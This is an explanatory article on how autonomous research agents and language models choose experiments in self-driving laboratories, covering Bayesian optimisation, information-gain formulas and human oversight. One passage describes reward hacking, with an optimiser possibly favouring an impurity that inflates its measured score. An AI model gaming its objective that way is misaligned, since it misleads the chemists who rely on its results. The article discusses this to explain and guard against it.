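# How autonomous research agents should choose experiments under human oversight

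## Automated laboratories and the people who oversee them

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and each result helps the software choose what to do next. Such laboratories are now common in chemistry and materials science, where the usual task is to find a good recipe among far more than anyone could try. The software that chooses the experiments and interprets the results is called a research agent. It may be a simple statistical program or a large language model. The overseer is the person responsible for deciding what the agent may do and for acting on its results.

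*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea of an AI scientist back about twenty years, to two robots that King helped to build. Adam, which studied yeast genes, started from competing hypotheses written in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Eve, which screened compounds for drug discovery, prioritized finding a good result efficiently over working from explicit hypotheses. Today's research agents inherit both aims, which sometimes require different experiments, because an experiment that distinguishes between hypotheses may not produce anything of practical use.

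Automation alone does not make a laboratory self-driving. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot dispensing liquids all night from a person's list does not choose the experiments. An optimisation program that picks the experiments is adaptive even if a student does all the pipetting.

### Once round the loop

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of a self-driving laboratory as a cycle: design an experiment, make the sample, test it, analyse the measurements, then design again. One such laboratory is RoboChem-Flex, a machine in Amsterdam that Pilon, Savino and colleagues built and ran on real reactions (*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, 2026). One of its jobs was to use light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom carrying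 three fluorines) to a pyrrole, a small ring-shaped molecule.

The chemists first set an objective that combined a high yield, meaning the share of the starting material that ends up as product, with a short time in the reactor, weighted nine to one. They also listed the eight variables the machine could change: the concentration, the amounts of three ingredients, the time in the reactor, the brightness of the lamp, which of five light-absorbing catalysts to use and which of two oxidants. A design is one setting of all eight. Even with three settings for each of the six numerical variables, there are 3⁶ × 5 × 2 = 7,290 designs. The campaign, meaning the whole series of experiments run towards that objective, consisted of 50 experiments.

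The first 15 designs came from a sampling method that spreads points evenly over the permitted ranges, because there were no results yet to learn from. For each design, pumps drew up the reagents and pushed a small slug of liquid through a tube under the lamp. A spectrometer measured the product, and software converted the reading into a yield.

The next experiment is chosen here, between analysis and design. The software fitted a surrogate model, in this case a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of any untried design, with an error range. A formula called an acquisition function then scored each possible design by combining its predicted outcome with the width of its error range, and the machine ran the highest-scoring design next.

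After 13 of these rounds, the campaign had reached a 71% yield in two minutes. Once three experiments in a row had given similar yields, a built-in rule made the software put more weight on uncertainty and send the machine into regions it had not tried. Over the next 21 runs, recipes that departed from the best one consistently did worse. These results were useful because they made a better recipe elsewhere less likely, but to anyone who glanced at the screen during those runs, the machine would have seemed to be abandoning a good recipe. The chemists later repeated the best recipe at larger scale and isolated a 70% yield.

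Liu and colleagues claim that a person is still needed in every iteration to go from analysis to design. RoboChem-Flex is a counterexample, at least for problems with a fixed set of variables and a score to maximise. The claim fits better where a result needs interpreting, for example because a sample failed or an unexpected by-product appeared.

People had also shaped the Amsterdam result before the first run by setting the ranges to be searched. The best recipe used the shortest reactor time, the most trifluoromethylating reagent and the most dilute solution that those ranges allowed. When an optimum sits at the edge of a range, a better one may lie outside it, and in this set-up it was up to the chemists to extend the range.

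### The laboratories of 2026

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which had compared their performance with another way of choosing experiments. Almost all used Bayesian optimisation, the method of surrogate model and score that RoboChem-Flex uses. In the median comparison, the algorithm needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference strategy to reach the same result. Most of these comparisons replayed tables of old measurements instead of running two physical campaigns side by side, so the figure comes largely from simulations that use real data.

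The machines have also become cheaper. The University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex democratisation of the autonomous synthesis robot* (2026) reports that the new system costs about $5,000 without analytical instruments, compared with more than $50,000 for its 2024 predecessor.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, one of the more expensive automated laboratories, mixes powders, bakes them and examines the products with X-rays. It goes through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Sisson (2026) describes the robots working alone at night until a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. Everything then halts, and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. The lab is also the source of the field's best-known embarrassment, a 2023 paper in *Nature* that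 reported dozens of new materials made in a matter of days. A later review, *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the tally as 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days. *Nature* corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and people had to settle the dispute over what the robots had made.

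Language models now design experiments for automated laboratories too. OpenAI connected GPT-5, one of its earlier models, to the robots of the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein in a cell-free mixture. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and brought the cost about 40% below a published benchmark. It also reports that, when given some new reagents, the model tried to fit in as many as it could and specified a negative volume of water. Technicians noticed the error and ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger total volume.

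That repair was sensible, but the mixture in the tube no longer matched the design. Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions an agent commands from those the apparatus produces and those the instruments measure. If nobody records a repair like this one, the agent will attribute the result to a mixture that was never made.

People still do a good deal of the work in automated laboratories. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Ginkgo's founders said humans have to supply the right questions and constraints. People also build the equipment. A self-driving laboratory runs the procedures its builders gave it, and adding new ones usually takes specialist engineering. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues gave part of that engineering to an agent. Their system developed the robot skills for a physical 96-well experiment on quantum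 dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, while researchers set the goals and approved the plans. King's list of what humans still do better includes practical feel for experiments, moral responsibility and spotting questions that are important, not merely tractable.

RoboChem-Flex has a "human-in-the-loop" mode, in which a person takes stored samples to a shared instrument and the readings go straight back to the optimiser. Here the phrase refers only to the person's labour, because the mode gives them no say in what the machine tries next.

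### The vocabulary of uncertainty

An agent that chooses experiments for what it might learn from them needs a way to represent its uncertainty. It can use a set of probabilities, called the prior before it sees a result and the posterior afterwards.

Suppose there are two explanations for a disappointing yield: the oxidant runs out, or the catalyst breaks down under the lamp. The agent gives each a prior of 50%. It then doubles the oxidant. If the oxidant was the problem, a better yield has a 90% chance; if the catalyst was, 20%. The yield improves. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance that its explanation gave to the actual result, and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

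0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The oxidant explanation now stands at 82%.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. In the oxidant example, the entropy fell from 1 bit to 0.68. If the yield had not changed, the probability of the oxidant explanation would have dropped to 11% and the entropy to 0.50. The agent can calculate both reductions before running the experiment. Their average, weighted by the probability of each result, is about 0.40 bits, which is the experiment's expected information gain.

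An agent cannot remove all uncertainty by running more experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives the result of an experiment as y = f(a, ω) + ε, where a is the action taken, ω is the unknown state of nature and ε is noise. Uncertainty about ω is epistemic, and more data can reduce it. Uncertainty from ε is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. If a coin is known to be fair, the uncertainty about its next toss is entirely aleatoric and remains one bit even after a thousand tosses.

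For one RoboChem-Flex campaign, Pilon and colleagues built a cheap spectrometer with readings so noisy that they reported the best yield as 70 ± 10%. They estimated how the error varied with conditions and included those estimates in the surrogate model, to keep the search from favoring designs that looked good only by chance.

This arithmetic depends on calibration, meaning that the agent's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an agent assigns 80% to each of a hundred predictions, about eighty should come true. If only sixty do, the agent is overconfident, and its estimates of information in bits are also wrong. The 90% and 20% in the oxidant example were assumptions, so the 82% calculated from them is only as reliable as they are.

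Reward hacking is a different kind of failure, in which the agent scores well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. It can happen without any ill intent. In an enzyme campaign, RoboChem-Flex's optimiser worked from the raw size of the desired product's peak in an instrument reading. If an impurity had enlarged that peak, the optimiser would have favoured conditions that produced the impurity just as readily. Pilon and colleagues guarded against such errors by repeating the best recipe at larger scale in all six case studies. For the pyrrole, the machine's figure and the isolated yield nearly agreed. In another light-driven reaction, the machine measured 58% and the chemists isolated 42%. Ordinary losses in purification and scale-up could explain the gap, so it is not evidence of hacking, but the chemists found it only by isolating the product.

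### Legible and steerable choices

A choice of experiment is legible if the overseer can tell why the agent picked this experiment over others and what result it expects. It is steerable if the overseer can change what the agent picks.

The 21 poor runs in the pyrrole campaign show why legibility matters. An overseer can recognize them as a deliberate check if they know the rule about three similar yields and see a low predicted yield with a wide error range beside each design. With only the yields to go on, they couldn't distinguish the check from a malfunction and might stop the campaign while the system was testing its answer.

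The enzyme campaign is the better example of steering. After the optimiser found good conditions for the main product, the chemists kept the data and set the optimiser to maximise a by-product instead. Within three rounds it found conditions that yielded enough of the by-product to identify and test.

A stop button lets an overseer halt a campaign without understanding it, and even perfect documentation of a choice doesn't help an overseer who has no way to change it.

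The volume of experiments makes both harder. The GPT-5 project tested about 600 reaction mixtures a day, so a person who spent one minute on each would have needed ten hours every day. There is also no known correct answer to check a design against. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the optimal experiment is a "hard-hard problem", hard to solve and hard to verify. Partly for that reason, the team chose a protein that glows green, so anyone can see whether the reaction worked.

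But the greatest difficulty comes from the rule the agent uses to select experiments. An agent that seeks out uncertainty chooses experiments with the widest error ranges, which are usually those where there are few or no earlier results. In the enzyme campaign, half of every batch went to designs chosen for that reason alone. People also find these experiments the hardest to judge, because they have little experience with similar ones. An experiment with a wide error range could yield an excellent recipe, waste reagents or cause a violent reaction, and the width of the range doesn't indicate which to expect.

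A chemist and a surrogate model are ignorant of somewhat different things, and much of the value of oversight comes from that difference. A model fitted to fifteen runs contains almost no chemistry. A chemist may see at once that a combination the model scores highly will decompose, which saves the run. This advantage shrinks as a campaign moves into reactions and materials that no one has worked with.

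How much that matters depends on the stakes and on who oversees the agent. RoboChem-Flex uses between 5 and 50 millionths of a mole of material per run, so most bad guesses there have minor consequences. Mistakes in biology can be more serious. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR that the difficulty of the subject used to keep inexperienced people out, and that AI could let people with little or no training run experiments with questionable goals. An overseer with so little training would not know enough to judge even the agent's first design, let alone anything new to science.

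## How uncertainty is turned into a choice of experiment

The oxidant test in the previous section had an expected information gain of 0.40 bits. To choose an experiment, an agent has to calculate this figure for every experiment it could run and pick the one with the largest. Someone first has to decide what the agent should be trying to learn about.

### Lindley's measure

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took the entropy that Claude Shannon had introduced for communication and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley's measure is the expected information gain of the oxidant example, written here with θ for the unknown quantity, x for the design and y for the result:

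EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, x)]

E_y is the average over the possible results.

This form is awkward to compute, because the agent has to imagine every result and work out a full posterior for each. Bayes' rule offers a way round. Both entropies are averages of a negative logarithm, so the gain is the average of log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) over the pairs of θ and y that the agent's model generates. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals the ratio of p(y | θ, x) to p(y | x). Swapping one ratio for the other gives

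EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, x)]

The first term, the predictive entropy, is the agent's total uncertainty about the result. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which the agent would still have if it knew θ because the experiment is noisy. The gain is the difference between them, which is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the result. This difference is the mutual information between the result and θ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the result is independent of θ.

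Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the same formula works whether the unknown θ is a constant of nature, the location of the best recipe, or a set of future predictions, as long as the agent can simulate θ and y together.

### Three tests

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, so the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty, and it can run only one of three tests. Test X comes out positive with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Test Y comes out positive with probability 0.5 under either hypothesis. Test Z comes out positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B.

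Take X by Lindley's first route. A positive result raises A to 90% and a negative one lowers it to 10%. Either way 0.469 bits remain, so the gain is 0.531. Z is lopsided. A positive result, which has a 35% chance, raises A to 86% and leaves 0.592 bits. A negative one lowers A to 31% and leaves 0.890. The weighted average is 0.786, for a gain of 0.214. The second route gives the same answers without any posteriors:

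| Test | Predictive entropy | Average noise entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Z | 0.934 | 0.720 | 0.214 |

An agent that ranked the tests by predictive entropy, running whichever it could predict least well, would rank the useless coin toss equal to X and above Z. The second column guards against spending the budget on noise, but only if the agent estimates the noise correctly.

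The gain also depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose it runs X, gets a positive result and now holds A at 90%. Running X again has an expected gain of only 0.211 bits. If the second result is negative, the two results cancel out, A drops back to 50%, and the agent's entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that a result can be informative, meaning that it moves the agent's beliefs a long way, and still increase its uncertainty. The information gained and the uncertainty removed are equal only on average, so an overseer shouldn't conclude from a rise in entropy that a run was wasted.

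### Predicting the yield of a recipe nobody has tried

In a campaign such as RoboChem-Flex's there is no short list of hypotheses. The unknown is a whole function f, which gives the true yield at every possible design. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the yields at any finite set of designs follow a joint normal distribution. To set one up, a person or a program supplies a starting guess m for the yield and a kernel k(x, x′), which says how strongly the yields at two designs vary together. Usually the kernel shrinks as the designs get further apart. After some results, the prediction at an untried design x has a mean μ and a standard deviation s:

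μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the vector of results so far, K is the matrix of covariances among the designs already run, k is the vector of covariances between x and each of those designs, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

With a single noise-free result, the matrix calculation reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent initially expects a yield of 50% for every design, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its first run yields exactly 70%. For a design whose yield has correlation r with that of the first run, the predicted mean becomes 50 + 20r and the standard deviation 20√(1 − r²). The prediction is then 66 ± 12 for a nearby design with r = 0.8, 62 ± 16 for one further away with r = 0.6, and still 50 ± 20 for a distant one with r = 0.

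The measured yields y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for s². With a fixed kernel, the width of the error bars therefore depends on where the agent has measured, not on the results. In practice, most software re-estimates the kernel as results come in, so surprising results can widen the error bars. But narrow bars around a prediction mostly mean that the agent has run an experiment the kernel treats as similar, which is a weaker assurance than they seem to give.

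### Scores for finding the best recipe

Acquisition functions differ in how they weigh the mean against the standard deviation. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, f\*, with a shortfall counting as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − f\*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (μ − f\*) / s

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The upper confidence bound is simpler:

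UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ s(x)

The weight κ says how many standard deviations of optimism to allow. For the three designs above, with f\* = 70, the scores are:

| Design | Prediction | EI | UCB, κ = 0.5 | UCB, κ = 2 | UCB, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 66 ± 12 | 3.05 | 72 | 90 | 114 |
| Middle | 62 ± 16 | 3.16 | 70 | 94 | 126 |
| Far | 50 ± 20 | 1.67 | 60 | 90 | 130 |

Given the same predictions, the agent chooses one of three designs depending on κ. Expected improvement is highest for the middle design, but by so little that a small change in the kernel would reverse the choice.

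Thompson sampling has no score at all. The agent draws one function f̃ at random from the Gaussian process and runs the design that maximises it:

x_next = argmax f̃(x), with f̃ drawn from p(f | results so far)

The agent therefore picks each design with a probability equal to the probability it assigns to that design being the best. Because the draws differ, a laboratory that runs eight reactions at once can take eight draws and get a varied set of designs without any extra method. But the overseer can't reconstruct a particular choice unless the software has saved the draw.

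All three methods are for finding a good result. Expected improvement suits a short campaign judged by its best recipe, but when measurements are noisy, f\* may just be a lucky reading and the formula needs adjusting. The upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling also suit campaigns in which every run counts, for example because each one makes product for sale. With the upper confidence bound and common kernels, the average shortfall from the best recipe provably shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, if κ grows on a suitable schedule and the Gaussian process could plausibly have generated the true function.

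Much laboratory work has a goal other than finding a maximum. In *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024) wanted to map where a material changes from one phase to another, a goal that doesn't come with a quantity to maximise. They asked staff and users at an X-ray facility how they decide where to measure next, then wrote a value function that is high where measurements change sharply between neighbouring samples. They fitted a Gaussian process to that value and applied two standard acquisition functions, expected improvement and upper confidence bound, so the scientific goal entered through the quantity being predicted. Over 300 simulated campaigns, both gave roughly a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid with the same number of measurements. They also applied the value function to two physical systems, a barium titanate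 sample and a nanoparticle synthesis. They warn that where readings are noisy, the value can be high because of noise rather than real change.

### Scores for learning a model

When the aim is to train a predictive model from few measurements, the standard score is Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Rainforth and colleagues define it as the expected information gain about the model's parameters, so the formula is the one from Lindley's second route, with the agent's current results D in place of a prior:

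BALD(x) = H[p(y | x, D)] − E_{θ | D} H[p(y | θ, x)]

The name makes sense if one pictures the posterior as a committee of models. Suppose an agent is learning to predict which mixtures will crystallise, and it draws ten models from its posterior. For one mixture, all ten give a 50% chance. For another, five give 95% and five give 5%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but the first mixture scores 0 and the second scores 0.71 bits, because only the second mixture's result would be strong evidence against half the models.

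Rainforth and colleagues mention a weakness of BALD, which is that it rewards learning about a model's parameters when people who train a model usually care about its predictions. Learning about a parameter that only affects mixtures nobody will ever make can still raise a design's score. Expected predictive information gain instead scores a design by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the results at a list of target designs. Somebody has to write that list, which is more work but lets a chemist specify which mixtures matter.

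### Why the gain is expensive to compute

The X, Y, Z example took a few lines because it had two hypotheses and two results. There is one other easy case. If the result depends linearly on unknowns with a normal prior, and the noise is normal too, the gain has an exact formula. For a single measurement of a Gaussian process it is

EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + s²(x) / σ²)

which is a signal-to-noise ratio in disguise. With s = 20 and a noise of 10 points, a run is worth 1.16 bits. With a noise of 40 points it is worth 0.16. If the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative design is always the one with the widest error range.

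Outside these cases someone has to estimate the gain, and for decades that was out of reach. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, describe criteria like Lindley's as largely intractable half a century ago. The basic method is nested Monte Carlo:

EIG(x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | θᵢ, x) − log( (1/M) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | θ′ⱼ, x) ) ]

The agent draws a value θᵢ from its prior and simulates a result yᵢ. It computes the probability of yᵢ given θᵢ, then the average probability of yᵢ over M fresh draws θ′ⱼ. It repeats this N times. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, scoring one design takes a million evaluations. Scoring all 7,290 designs on the coarse grid of the pyrrole campaign would take 7.29 billion, and the agent would have to start again after each experimental result.

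The estimate is also too high on average, because the formula subtracts the logarithm of an average over a few draws, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true probability. For Test X with M = 1, the estimated gain averages 1.27 bits, although the true gain is 0.53 bits and there was only one bit to learn. Raising M reduces the bias but multiplies the computation. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error usually falls no faster than the total computation to the power −2/3, so halving the typical error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

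To choose an experiment, though, the agent only has to rank the options correctly. With M = 1, the same estimator gives Z 0.47 bits and Y 0, which widens the gaps between the three tests but keeps them in the correct order. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, saw the gaps widen in most of their problems and made use of it. Their method uses one set of simulated draws for both averages and for all designs. It leaves out the draw that produced the result being evaluated, because including it would narrow the gaps. After every eight new draws, it compares each design with the current leader and drops any that looks worse with more than 99% confidence in three consecutive checks. In a synthetic problem with ten designs and known gains, where the best beat the runner-up by only 5%, it picked the right one in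 all 1,000 trials. Sample reuse and noise averaging alone cut the model runs needed for perfect accuracy by a factor of about 100 compared with plain nested Monte Carlo. All of these results come from simulations, including an example with a model of a ventilated lung.

Other methods replace the hard part of the formula with an approximation that a computer learns. If q(θ | y, x) is any approximation to the posterior, then

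EIG(x) ≥ E[ log q(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) ]

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence of q from the true posterior, which can't be negative. A bad approximation can therefore underestimate the gain but not overestimate it, and a program can improve q and the design together by maximizing the right-hand side. Approximating p(y | x) in a similar way gives an upper bound, so the true gain lies between the two. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) proved another kind of bounds, which keep the signal-to-noise form of the exact formula and need no nested sampling. These bounds are equal in the linear, normal case, and the gap between them widens as a problem departs from it.

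One popular lower bound on information gain measures how well a result distinguishes the true θ from L decoys, so it can never exceed log(L + 1), however good the experiment is. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TestBED*, ran into this limit when they trained neural networks to find hidden signal sources in a simulation. With 2,000 decoys, the limit is 7.6 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so the bound can't distinguish between campaigns that gather more than that. The networks got close to the limit within an hour of a twelve-hour training run. The best network in the comparison gathered at least 18.6 nats. It was trained on a loss for its final predictions, which has no such limit.

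### Looking beyond the next experiment

The methods described so far score one experiment at a time. The agent runs the experiment with the highest score, updates its beliefs and repeats. This can go badly wrong even when every score is exact.

Suppose the question is whether two catalyst samples came from the same supplier, and each is equally likely to have come from either of two suppliers. Identifying one sample's supplier gives zero bits about the question, but identifying both answers it. Suppose also that test Z is a crude direct comparison of the samples, with a gain of 0.214 bits as before. An agent that has two runs left and looks only one step ahead will choose Z, update, and choose Z again, for an expected total of 0.375 bits. Using the two runs to identify both suppliers would have given the full bit, but the agent never starts because the first identification gives zero bits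 by itself.

Scoring the experiments in a batch separately can overstate how much information they provide together. If a laboratory runs two copies of test X at once, their separate scores add up to 1.06 bits, even though there is only one bit to learn. Their joint score is 0.74 bits. Batches therefore need to be scored jointly, but the number of possible batches grows so fast with batch size that most programs use an approximation.

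An agent can plan ahead by searching a tree of possible designs, the results each might produce, the design it would choose after each result, and so on. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, tested this on a simulated economics study. The agent learns a person's preferences by asking them to compare baskets of goods, and has a limited budget for changing the baskets between questions. Choosing one step at a time gathered 5.26 units of information, planning one further step gathered 7.03, and planning three further steps gathered 6.36. The researchers suspect that errors in the approximate posterior build up along the deeper branches. The drop from 7.03 to 6.36 may be chance, because the error ranges overlap, but there is no sign that the extra depth helped, and the computation required grows exponentially with depth. In a second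 set of simulations, planning helped when the budget allowed about ten measurements but made no difference when it allowed about twenty.

The alternative is to plan before the campaign. A design policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the results so far and returns the next design. It is trained on thousands of simulated campaigns to maximise the total gain, and in the laboratory it then returns each design almost instantly. Because it goes straight from results to design without scoring the alternatives, the overseer loses the scores that a one-step agent has for each design it rejected.

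Simulated comparisons give mixed results on how much policies gain by thinking ahead. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) compared several policies, including ALINE, which learns mainly from the immediate payoff of each design. ALINE did well at finding hidden sources, where any reading can follow any other, but poorly at measuring the properties of a swinging pendulum, where each push changes what the next one can reveal. In the broader benchmark by Kerrigan and colleagues, no method was best on every problem. Giving a network the number of runs already made, and so the number remaining, raised one method's total from 5.7 to 14.3 nats, a bigger effect than most differences between methods. A well-tuned static plan, with every experiment fixed in advance, performed strongly on several popular test problems, which Kerrigan and colleagues take as a sign that those problems are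 too easy to separate the methods. Where static plans do perform well, they also help oversight, because a person can read the whole plan before anything runs. In all these comparisons, the simulated results came from the same model that the policies trained on, an advantage they would not have in a real laboratory.

### Information that changes no decision

Lindley set decisions aside on purpose. Most laboratories can't, because at the end of a campaign someone has to scale up a recipe or drop it. Decision theory has its own score for that situation, the expected value of sample information:

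EVSI(x) = E_y [ max_a E[U(a, θ) | y, x] ] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

U(a, θ) is the payoff of taking action a when the truth is θ. The first term is the payoff the decision-maker can expect if they see the result before acting, and the second is the payoff they can expect if they act now, so an experiment has no value if none of its possible results would change the action.

The earlier example, with hypotheses A and B equally likely, can be extended to a company deciding whether to scale up a recipe. Scaling up earns $10,000 if A is true and loses $190,000 if B is true, while dropping the recipe costs nothing, so scaling up makes sense only above 95% confidence in A. Test X, the most informative of the three tests, can raise confidence in A to 90% at most. The company would therefore drop the recipe whatever the result, so X is worth $0. A fourth test, W, looks for a by-product that can appear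 only if A is true, and even then appears one time in five. W's information gain is 0.108 bits, a fifth of X's. But W has a one in ten chance of a positive result, which would prove A and let the company earn $10,000 by scaling up, so W is worth $1,000.

This example favours decision value over information only if the company can afford just one run. Two positive results from X would raise the probability of A to 98.8%, enough to go ahead, so two runs of X are worth $3,100, compared with $1,800 for two runs of W. An agent that maximised decision value one step at a time would have rejected X as worthless. Bits are a crude measure of usefulness, but they capture progress towards a decision that is still several experiments away, which is a fair reason to keep using them early in a campaign.

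The two scores are more closely related than the example suggests. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) credits José Bernardo with showing in 1979 that Lindley's measure is a decision value for someone whose only task is to report probabilities and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Rossa and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the expected loss of a decision always amounts to minimising some measure of uncertainty, and vice versa. Measuring uncertainty in bits therefore implies a particular loss, even if that choice was unintentional.

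An agent that maximises information gain can choose worse experiments if it targets the wrong unknown. In one simulation, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit after looking at five small patches of the image. Its accuracy was 71.4% with random patches, 81.8% when it chose patches to learn as much as possible about the image, and 95.1% when it chose them to learn as much as possible about the digit. Choosing patches to minimise classification error gave 97.4%. Most of the gap between 81.8% and 97.4% therefore came from seeking information about the image instead of the digit.

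Training a policy on the error measure of interest doesn't guarantee the best results on that measure either. In one drug-dosing simulation, Kerrigan and colleagues found that a policy trained on one error measure did better on a second measure than the policy trained on the second. They also found that policies with similar information gains can produce data that differ substantially in how useful they are for later predictions.

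A person has to supply the payoffs, whatever the method. If a failed scale-up lost $20,000 instead of $190,000 and the chemistry stayed the same, test X would be worth $3,500 on its own and W would still be worth $1,000, so the agent should run X first.

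## Language models that choose experiments

The scores in the previous section need either a list of hypotheses with probabilities or a surrogate model, which someone has to build for every new problem. A language model, trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, already contains a good deal of information about chemistry and biology. It can suggest an experiment from a description in plain English.

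Researchers use language models to choose experiments in three ways. In the simplest, the model receives a prompt with the goal, the permitted designs and the results so far, reasons in writing, and answers with the next experiment. In a hybrid, the model proposes hypotheses or candidate experiments, and a statistical routine scores them and picks one. A model can also supervise an ordinary optimiser, setting it up and stepping in when something goes wrong.

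### An early test of letting the model choose

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simulated worlds in which a language model can run experiments. In one it looks for hidden signal sources, in another it measures the spread of a disease, and in a third it works out how a person weighs a small reward now against a larger one later. Each world is a small probabilistic program with hidden parameters. The language model picks a design, sees a simulated result, and repeats this up to ten times. It then predicts results it hasn't seen.

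Because the researchers had written the programs, they could use nested Monte Carlo to estimate the expected information gain of any experiment. They compared each experiment the model chose with the best of 100 random ones and called the shortfall "regret". If the model's experiment is expected to yield 0.3 bits and the best random one 0.8 bits, the regret is 0.5 bits. This measure counts only information about the parameters of the true program. The model doesn't know the form of that program, so an experiment that mainly helps it find the form may score poorly.

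In these now dated results, GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested. Telling the models what a problem was about often worsened their predictions after ten experiments. In some cases, this was because a model assumed too much at the start (for example, that a signal fades symmetrically around the origin) and kept the assumption regardless of the results. In the delayed-reward world, GPT-4o's error grew as it ran more experiments. Letting it write and fit statistical models didn't reliably help, because it tended to pick forms that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved data.

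In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) reran seven of the ten worlds with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents he compared solved the delayed-reward world almost perfectly, including one that let the language model choose the experiments.

### Do the results affect the choice?

A model that picks good experiments may be relying entirely on what it learned in training. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by giving models false results. The models had to find genes that change a cell's behaviour in a particular way when switched off. In each of five rounds, a model could test 128 of more than 18,000 genes, with the results taken from tables of real measurements. The researchers showed the model the true results in one version of the task and shuffled them among the genes in the other.

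Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 hits per dataset with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones, compared with 30 for random choice. The model's prior knowledge therefore helped, but the feedback from four rounds of experiments had no measurable benefit. Two small open models also did no better with true results than with shuffled ones. All three models date from 2024, so the test doesn't show whether current ones would fail it.

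Gupta and colleagues also compared ways of choosing on equal budgets of 640 genes. One statistical method was a Gaussian process. Another, linear UCB, applies the upper confidence bound to a simpler, linear model. In their hybrid, the language model names five genes per round and a routine fills the batch with the most similar genes not yet tested. The table gives the average number of hits in each of the five datasets:

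| Who or what chose the genes | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 35 |
| Gaussian process | 139 | 24 | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| Linear UCB | 110 | 98 | 51 | 75 | 87 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65 | 84 | 39 | 46 | 60 |
| Hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet | 179 | 95 | 68 | 64 | 47 |

The researchers' conclusion that classical methods consistently beat language models is true of linear UCB but not of the Gaussian process, which did worse than chance on four of the five datasets. A laboratory that replaced its language model with a badly matched surrogate would have lost hits. The hybrid came first on two datasets and linear UCB on three. In a similar test on molecules, linear UCB beat the Claude hybrid on two of three datasets. A language model is less likely to know anything about a particular small molecule than about a particular human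 gene, because human genes are finite in number and heavily studied, while the number of possible small molecules is enormous.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found much the same pattern in code optimisation. Feedback helped language models in domains where they had strong prior knowledge, but could make their search less stable in other domains.

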